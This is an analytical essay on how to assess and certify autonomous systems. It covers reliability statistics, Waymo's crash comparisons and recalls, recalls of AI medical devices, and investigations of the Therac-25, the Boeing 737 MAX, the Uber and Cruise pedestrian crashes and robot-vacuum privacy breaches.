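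A safety subsystem can justify a stronger claim if it is simple enough that it might be perfect. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, describes a complex main system with a very simple backup that only has to bring everything to a safe state. Suppose the main system fails dangerously once in 1,000 demands, and the assessor thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the backup contains any fault. The assessor can multiply these figures to get one in a million, because a perfect backup never fails, however hard the situation. Adding one in 100,000 for causes that could defeat both systems, such as a misunderstood requirement, gives a total of about 1.1 in 100,000, almost all of it from these shared causes. The design also needs a safe state to fall back on. A car can usually reach one by pulling over, but an aircraft in flight has none.

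### What the records leave out

These calculations depend on somebody noticing and recording every failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined what happens when the records contain too little detail. They considered a runtime monitor that checks a car's planned manoeuvres and either allows them or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre, but a crude log might record only that it failed.

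The missing detail makes no difference until the monitor fails, but it can matter a great deal after a single failure. In their example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who doesn't know what kind of mistake it was would ask for roughly ten billion more correct decisions before regaining 95% confidence, while one who does know would ask for about ten trillion. If that assessor also had no evidence that even a good monitor must sometimes make each kind of mistake, no amount of further testing would be enough.

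Knowing which kind of mistake a monitor made can make an assessor less confident in it. A good monitor might almost never make one particular kind of mistake, so a single mistake of that kind would be strong evidence that the monitor is bad. An assessor who knows only that the monitor made a mistake cannot draw this conclusion and ends up too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every mix of mistakes consistent with the log and using the worst result.

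Their figures are for single decisions by one component, and they do not estimate how many crashes would result. There is also a practical difficulty that a better log format alone would not solve. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to work out what the car would otherwise have done before anyone can say whether braking was a mistake.

### New software, new cities and simulated miles

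The 3/*r* rule applies to one system in one set of conditions. If the maker changes the software, or the car moves to a city with more cyclists, *r* may change. Software adds to this problem because a small difference in conditions can change its behaviour abruptly. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will almost certainly hold 39, but a program that handles one junction correctly may fail at another that looks nearly the same.

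The company with 3,000 taxis would drive about 23 million miles a month. If it updated its software every month and had to restart the count each time, even a month without a death would show only that the death rate was below 13 per 100 million miles, about 12 times the human rate in RAND's example. Most updates probably change little that affects safety, so restarting the count every time is too strict. But to keep the earlier miles in the count, somebody has to show that the particular update made no important change.

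Zhao and colleagues calculated how such an argument affects the number of miles needed. Suppose the car has driven the 69 million miles in one city without a death, and the company wants to make the same claim for a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the company needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, the company needs about 19 million. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than in the first city, because the assessor's initial 90% belief applied only to the first city. The same figures hold for a new version of the software in the same city.

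*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studies a car that moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged. Even if an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, 1,000 failure-free traffic scenarios in winter replace only about 120 in summer. The paper leaves changes to the software for future work.

Simulation avoids the shortage of test miles. Waymo had simulated more than ten billion miles by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, and a company can run every new version through the same situations overnight. For some systems, fast testing even solves the problem. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system has to respond only once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that meets the one-in-a-billion requirement can be expected to fail for the first time after about 16 months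 of testing. Flight controls and cars respond many times a second, so fast testing helps much less with them.

Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that the doubt then shifts from the number of miles to the simulator. Simulated pedestrians do only what their programmers allow, and the program that decides whether each test went well can also be wrong. If an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the simulator omits a situation that makes the car more dangerous than a human driver, no number of simulated miles can raise the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver above 90%. Simulation is good at exposing faults in situations somebody has thought of, but it cannot show whether the car is safe in situations nobody thought to include.

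### What this means for a certifier

The fourth step of the argument from delegation is that ordinary testing does not settle whether a system is safe. The arithmetic strongly supports this for failures that kill people, at least before a system enters service, but not for frequent, minor ones. A few million miles of driving can reveal a good deal about ordinary crashes, and a maker of robot vacuum cleaners can rely on testing.

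Driving a car for 100,000 miles without a death shows almost nothing about its death rate, even if an independent laboratory runs the test honestly. A certifier therefore has to examine other evidence, such as how the system is designed, whether a simple backup can make it safe, what engineers have proved about it, and how closely the simulator matches the road. The certifier also needs a precise claim to judge this evidence against. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability must be explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. For a driverless taxi, this would mean specifying the software version, the city, the weather and the kind of harm.

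The assessor's independence matters most in the choice of starting beliefs. In the example by Zhao and colleagues, a company that persuades its assessor to start at 90% confidence instead of 10% saves about 400 million miles of driving. Independence also matters when assessing the claim that an update or a new city is no worse than the old one, because a few percentage points of confidence can save tens of millions of miles. The maker has the best information for these judgements, but it also has much to gain from optimistic ones.

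## Service records: what systems in use have shown

Once a fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles among the public, its record provides evidence that no test before launch could, and assessors can rely less on their starting beliefs. There is a strong case for judging a system by that record alone. An injury rate measures what people care about. It includes the effects of situations nobody thought to list, roughly as often as they happen, and can be calculated without understanding how the software makes its decisions. As Waymo points out, safety researchers already evaluate electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking this way. If driverless cars hurt far fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets, a certifier's opinion of the software may seem irrelevant.

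### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes crash rates for its cars and for human drivers on similar streets, which work out at roughly these numbers of crashes:

| Type of crash | Waymo's cars | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
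|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was injured | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's researchers calculated the figures for human drivers from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the taxis operate. They counted only passenger vehicles and excluded freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. The human rate of injury crashes varied greatly by location, at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

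The researchers also had to make the two sets of crashes comparable. Waymo must report almost any contact that causes damage, while people often don't tell the police even when somebody is hurt. The researchers therefore focused on the more serious crashes and raised the human injury figure, because by a federal estimate 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

The comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers uses the number of vehicles in crashes rather than the number of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, the rate is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo's records cover only its own cars, so the second rate is the fair comparison. The count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car helped to cause them, because police records also leave out such vehicles.

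Chance could plausibly account for about 27 injury crashes either way, which puts the reduction between roughly 79% and 85%. Doubts about the allowance for unreported crashes in the human figures matter more, since the reduction would be about 74% without it. Waymo's taxis also sometimes drive empty, so they carry fewer people who could get hurt. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and the airbag comparison shows the same 82% reduction with no allowance for unreported crashes.

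The comparison is still imperfect because the researchers could not adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the gap. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of those that remain. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault.

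### Too few miles to judge deaths

Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die on the roads, or 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would lead to about 3.4 deaths, or about three at the lower 2013 rate that Kalra and Paddock used. This is only a rough guide to the risk on city streets, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

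Waymo does not give a separate figure for deaths because, it says, its cars haven't driven far enough to make the comparison meaningful. The arithmetic supports this. Cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a 3% chance of driving the distance Waymo's have without a death, and about a 15% chance of at most one. Cars that were 80% less deadly would still have about a 50% chance of at least one. Zero deaths would therefore be fairly good evidence that the cars are no deadlier than the average human driver, but one death would be weak evidence either way.

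The figure for serious injuries and deaths combined is more informative. It is based on only about three crashes, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between 85% and 99%. Waymo includes a crash in this group only when a police report confirms how serious it was, so the count may be too low if reports are missing, but three more crashes would still leave a reduction of about 90%. A large reduction in deaths is therefore likely, unless the cars' serious crashes are unusually deadly.

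Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how accurately the company's simulator represents the other people on the road.

### Closed lanes, school buses and floods

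On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and that another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that safety problems had already halted the company's freeway rides in California once that year.

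The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they could not affect an injury rate. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways anyway.

The cars had made similar mistakes in the spring, which Waymo reported to NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). For a company that owns its cars, a recall is largely a formal notice of a safety defect and a software update. The report describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had prioritised avoiding another hazard, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software in June and started to resume freeway rides on 25 June.

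*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo issued a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, it was keeping them off freeways because it had no final fix.

Waymo changed its software to deal with this situation and put the cars back on freeways, but they kept entering closed lanes. People who would rely on recalls instead of approval before sale assume that a maker can find and remove the cause of a fault, which Waymo's change did not fully do. An outside examiner with a varied set of staged closures might have caught the remaining problem, although nobody can be sure.

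In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars passed stopped school buses because of a software update. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly determined that they were in the way, and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The millions of miles its cars had driven before the update could not have shown this behaviour, because it arose only when the new prediction software interacted with the existing feature.

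This fix may not have been enough either. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. At least one of them, the January case in Austin, involved a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

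In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Narrowing the operational design domain is sensible when the software handles a situation badly, but it means that the injury rate partly reflects good decisions by staff about where the cars shouldn't go.

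Another recall in November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The car could handle the usual situation but not a small variation on it.

Driverless cars can also do harm without hitting anything. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA wrote to the industry in July about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers, including by blocking ambulances. Crash statistics would not include the death if a patient died because an ambulance arrived late.

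In defence of the record, these events hurt very few people, and Waymo's cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. People also drive into roadworks and past school buses. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on that recall. Without a similar figure for closed lanes, it is hard to know whether eleven incidents in six weeks is a lot.

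But seven cars made the same mistake on one day, and construction zones often have people working on foot. The margins of error for Waymo's crash rates assume that crashes happen independently. A fault shared by thousands of cars could cause several deaths in one night, so a low crash rate to date is weaker evidence about rare disasters than those margins suggest.

### Who collects the figures and who can check them

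Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. The companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, and without that number nobody can calculate a crash rate. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi company that volunteers its driverless mileage. The public therefore cannot tell whether its competitors have higher or lower crash rates.

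Anyone can download the list of crashes that Waymo counted, with their reference numbers in the federal database, and repeat the calculation. They still have to trust Waymo's mileage and much of what it reports about each crash. This is a limitation because a company's report can be incomplete. Cruise's account of its 2023 collision left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurers' research body IIHS, analyses crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024. The researchers discarded about a quarter of the reports, including duplicates, events off public roads and cases where no real crash took place. They then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had been in 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers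 would have had. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Its results for all police-reportable crashes varied much more between cities, with 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The agreement on injuries is good evidence that Waymo did not get its result by choosing a convenient method, although both calculations use mileage that only Waymo can supply.

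*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. This method does not require mileage figures, so it covers every company that files reports, but it cannot show how often any company's cars crash.

Crash reports also leave out incidents in which a car enters a closed lane and hits nothing. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case of the school bus fault, and a driver's video made the incident with the highway patrol widely known. A company that monitored its cars less carefully could appear to have a better record. IIHS thinks current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

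### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

The United States also has a public record for medical devices that use AI, such as software that reads scans. Nearly all of these devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a maker using this route only has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, without first running a trial on patients.

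Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the Food and Drug Administration's recall database and found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. They estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall within a year of clearance, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five, so the risk was highest in the first year. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

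A later analysis, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed 903 devices and found that 43, or 4.8%, were recalled. The rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. But it was also 12.1% for devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% for software alone, which makes it less certain that clinical studies before approval prevent recalls.

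Ren and colleagues then used a statistical model to allow for such differences. For a typical combined device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The ranges around these estimates overlap almost completely. Clinical studies may well prevent some recalls, but the data are too sparse to show how many.

A recall rate is also a much poorer measure of safety than Waymo's injury rate, because it counts recalled devices rather than injured patients. If software misses a tumour, the doctor and the patient may never find out. A low recall rate for diagnostic software could therefore mean that the software is good, or that few people check its answers.

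These devices had passed an official review, so approval based on thin evidence can leave patients to discover the faults, much as no approval would. Lee and colleagues suggest stronger testing before clearance, or clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. The second option would make a good service record a condition of keeping clearance.

### The cost of waiting for safer cars

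Demanding more evidence before release can also lead to deaths, as Kalra and Paddock warned. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled this risk in a 2017 study for RAND. According to Waymo's summary, they compared releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early release could prevent more harm.

Such a result depends partly on whether early release speeds up improvement, as a simplified example shows. Suppose driverless cars would do a tenth of American driving, a share that now leads to about 4,000 deaths a year. Cars that are 10% safer than people would save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 3,600. If the 90% safer cars will arrive in ten years regardless, releasing the first cars now saves 4,000 lives in the meantime. If experience on the road brings the safer cars forward by two years, early release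 saves another 6,400.

If crashes by the early cars turned the public against the technology and delayed the safer cars, each year of delay would lead to 3,600 more deaths, so a delay of about 13 months would cancel the benefit of early release. The argument also assumes that people would otherwise have driven themselves, and not taken a bus or train.

The most doubtful assumption is that anyone can recognise a car that is 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's method, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take more than 40 billion miles of driving, so an authority would have to decide on release long before it had that evidence. If the cars were 10% more dangerous than people, releasing them early would cause 400 more deaths a year.

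Waymo's current cars have such a low rate of injury crashes on city streets, compared with human drivers, that keeping them off those streets until they were nearly perfect would probably cause a good deal of avoidable harm. This record supports letting a proven service continue, but it is no reason to assume that a new company's cars, or Waymo's own cars on freeways, are equally safe.

The main objection to relying on service records is that a company can build one only by exposing people to the risk the record is supposed to measure. Starting with closed tracks and a few streets, as Waymo does, can reduce that risk, but somebody still has to decide when the cars are safe enough to drive on public roads for the first time.

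Waymo says that it judges each new version before release using a safety case, its name for an assurance case, rather than its crash record, and that it later uses crash data to check whether this process works. A company launching its first driverless car has no crash data for such a check, so the public depends entirely on the quality of the assurance case and of whoever examines it.

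## Accident investigations: how delegated decisions have failed

Crash rates measure how often a system fails, but investigators have to study individual accidents to learn why it failed and whether an outside examiner could have prevented the failure. The five cases here involve a radiation machine, an airliner, two self-driving cars and some robot vacuum cleaners. Only some of these systems were fully autonomous, since the radiation machine had an operator, the airliner had pilots and one of the cars had a test driver. But in each case people relied on software for something that a person or a simpler device could have done.

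### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 treated cancer with electrons for shallow tumours and X-rays for deeper ones. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the machine. Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s, and the machines gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

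AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if something was wrong. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for most of this protection, and one person had written that software over several years. When AECL analysed the machine's safety in 1983, it left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without explaining how it got that figure. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified that he meant hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the software failed less than about once in 900 hours.

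The first known victim, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician at once that the machine had burned her. The technician said this was impossible, and AECL's engineers later told the hospital's physicist much the same. After a second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, modified the machines and announced that they were at least 100,000 times safer. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip, and staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL told the hospital, in a reply quoted by Leveson and Turner, that the machine could not have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

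The cause began to emerge at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, which had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years without a serious accident. On 21 March 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She quickly corrected the entry, and the screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to continue.

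The patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the second dose hit him. The operator was in another room and could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. His prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine, could not reproduce the fault, and suggested that the centre might have an electrical problem. The centre put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

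The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator to reproduce the error and found that it depended on how fast she typed. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator corrected the entry during that time, one part of the program could keep the settings for X-rays while another positioned the equipment for electrons, and the program did not check that the two matched.

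The Therac-20 had the same bug, but it never injured anyone because the machine's protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, new students making unusual corrections blew the machine's fuses as often as three times a week.

The accidents strongly support the argument's fourth step, that a maker's assurances and ordinary testing are not enough to establish whether a system is safe. They give qualified support to the third step, that users cannot judge the system, because patients knew immediately that something had hurt them and a user, Hager, found the fault. But Hager had professional training, measuring equipment and the help of an operator with a good memory, and two patients had already received fatal overdoses by the time he found the fault.

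An examiner at the time might not have found the bug. Leveson and Turner write that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had little experience of such problems and extended its procedures to cover software only afterwards. But an examiner could have asked, without knowing the code, what would stop the beam if the software was wrong. Removing individual bugs was not enough. In January 1987, eight months after the FDA had declared the machine defective, a different software error led to another overdose in Yakima while the FDA and AECL were still negotiating over repairs. AECL eventually had to add hardware safeguards. J.A. Rawlinson, a physicist at the Ontario Cancer Institute, proposed that an independent panel analyse the safety of every new type of accelerator before anyone used it.

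The Therac-25 made no complicated decisions, so the case is evidence about handing safety checks to software more than about autonomy. That problem persists. Thirty years later, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

### Boeing 737 MAX: a certified aircraft that crashed twice

The 737 MAX is the hardest case for supporters of certification, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified it. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people on board.

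Boeing had fitted larger engines to a design that the FAA first certified in 1967. The engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

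*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes both crashes. On 28 October 2018, a mechanic for the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted a refurbished sensor that was off by about 21 degrees. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the spare seat, realised what was happening and told the crew to switch off power to the tail control. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention this step in the maintenance log. The following morning, another crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight began giving false readings just after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed after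 about six minutes, killing 157 people.

Before the first crash, Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. The Lion Air captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours, but he could not judge a function he did not know about. The case therefore supports the third step even for highly trained users.

Boeing had commercial reasons to say little about MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator, and Southwest had ordered 200. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might have a "greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more control at low speeds. A few hours later, the FAA, unaware of the redesign, agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from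 the pilots' manual.

Boeing also relied on pilots to correct any malfunction quickly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had assumed pilots would do so within three seconds and had never simulated MCAS activating repeatedly. Yet in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a single false activation and called the result "catastrophic". The House committee's staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

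The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. In 2015, one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, one raised concerns about false readings and repeated activation, but colleagues did not properly address these concerns and the employee did not pass them on to the FAA. In an internal survey that year, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived "undue pressure".

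Other reviews reached conclusions similar to those of the committee's staff, who might have had political reasons to be harsh. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other countries' or regions' aviation authorities, found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a whole in the documents it gave the FAA. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. The reviewers said that delegation, which most aviation authorities use, requires close oversight, but they did not blame delegation in itself. The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which means that a dangerous aircraft could be certified without anyone breaking the rules.

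In the case of MCAS, certification gave passengers false confidence. Defenders of certification can fairly reply that nobody independent had really examined the system, but any failure of certification could be excused by saying that the process was not genuine. Passengers have to rely on certification as authorities carry it out.

The fifth step is only that an independent body *can* establish what users cannot, and the record supports it. Boeing already had the simulator result, and its employees had asked the right questions. An examiner with that information could have seen the danger using existing techniques. The remedy was also fairly ordinary. According to Boeing (2019), MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once after a false reading, and can no longer overpower the pilot. The FAA (2021) put the single sensor and the repeated commands first among the safety issues it reviewed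 before letting the aircraft fly again.

The case is also relevant to the practice of correcting a product only after accidents. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for regaining control but let the MAX keep flying, and a second one crashed four months later.

### Tempe: a pedestrian the software did not recognise

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lights, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and a test driver sat behind the wheel.

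Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the NTSB's finding that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 40 mph, a car covers about 330 feet in that time, and hard braking on a dry road would stop it in about 80 feet. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time the label changed. It therefore kept treating her as a new object and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

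*Blind Spot* reports that 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round what it had classified as a stationary object. It then identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was probably too late to stop, but hard braking could still have greatly reduced the speed of the collision. Uber had disabled emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, and had programmed the car to wait for a second in such situations to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car began to slow gently and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before it hit the woman.

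The Volvo had its own automatic braking, but Uber had switched that off too. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber said it was incompatible with the self-driving system. The test driver was the only remaining safeguard, and she was watching a video on her phone, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the test drivers in each car from two to one.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, and Arizona for overseeing the tests too loosely. Putting most of the blame on the driver seems a little harsh, since decades of research had shown that people are bad at watching over automated systems. But Uber had told her to watch the road, and even a glance at it in the last few seconds might have saved Herzberg.

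The second step in the argument is that systems meet situations nobody listed in advance. The Tempe crash is poor evidence for that, because people cross roads away from crossings every day. KPBS (2019) reports the NTSB's finding that the software did not recognise Herzberg as a jaywalking pedestrian. An outside examiner could have exposed the problem by pushing a dummy and a bicycle across a test track. Uber told investigators that its later software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, so the problem was not beyond the technology of the time.

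No authority had to approve the software before Uber tested it on public roads. Uber's testing unit also had no formal safety plan or separate safety division, which an examiner could have discovered by asking for the documents. The NTSB later asked NHTSA to require companies testing self-driving cars to submit safety self-assessments (NHTSA, 2020), a much milder requirement than certification.

Herzberg had not chosen to rely on the software, so the first step of the argument has to include people who depend on an autonomous system only because they are in its way.

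### Cruise: a safe stop that was not safe

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull the car over to get it out of traffic. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet before stopping again.

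Pulling over is a standard way for a Level 4 vehicle to reach a safe stop, but a person who had just run somebody over would almost certainly have got out to look before moving the car. Nobody would think to write that rule down for a human driver, so the accident is better evidence for the second step than Tempe is. An examiner who staged crashes with a dummy might have tried one with the dummy trapped under the car, but could easily have missed that case.

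Cruise's disclosures to regulators mattered as much as the crash. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that before Cruise met officials the day after the crash, more than 100 employees knew the car had dragged a pedestrian. Staff tried to show regulators the full video in several meetings, but a poor internet connection may have kept the regulators from seeing the dragging, and nobody from Cruise pointed it out. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars.

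The fourth step already cites this episode as a reason not to rely on the maker's word alone. A regulator that relies on a company's account therefore needs a way to get the data behind it, whether the regulator certifies products before sale or only punishes companies afterwards.

People who prefer liability and recalls to certification can also cite this case. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software, paid fines and compensated the victim, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. But these consequences followed largely because the truth came out within weeks, and they might have been much milder otherwise.

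### Robot vacuum cleaners: cameras in the home

The worst harm Fisher and colleagues foresaw from a robot vacuum cleaner was someone tripping over it. Once makers added cameras and internet connections, the vacuum could also harm people without physical contact.

In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that workers had shared photographs taken by test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 in private online groups. One showed a woman on the toilet. iRobot had sent the images to Scale AI, a company that pays people to label pictures so that software can learn from them. iRobot said the robots were modified test units, not products on sale, and that their users had agreed to data collection, though presumably not to workers sharing the pictures in online groups.

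The navigation software did not cause this leak. Certifying the model sold in shops would not have covered the test units, and even a perfect examination of the robot would have missed what happened to its pictures on another company's computers. To prevent the leak, an examiner would have had to trace the data from the robot to the people who labelled it.

In the second case, strangers took control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuum cleaners in several American cities in May 2024. ABC, the Australian public broadcaster, reported that a family in Minnesota heard racist abuse coming from theirs, and that their app showed somebody was using its camera and remote controls. Months earlier, security researchers had found serious weaknesses in Ecovacs products and tried to warn the company. Ecovacs said the attackers had used passwords stolen elsewhere.

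Ecovacs advertised that TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, had certified the X2's privacy and security. If the attackers used stolen passwords, the examiners may have tested the robot properly and still left its owners exposed, because people often reuse passwords. But independent researchers found weaknesses in the certified robot, so the certificate gave buyers more confidence than was warranted. Certifiers' incentives may partly explain this, as may attack methods discovered after the tests.

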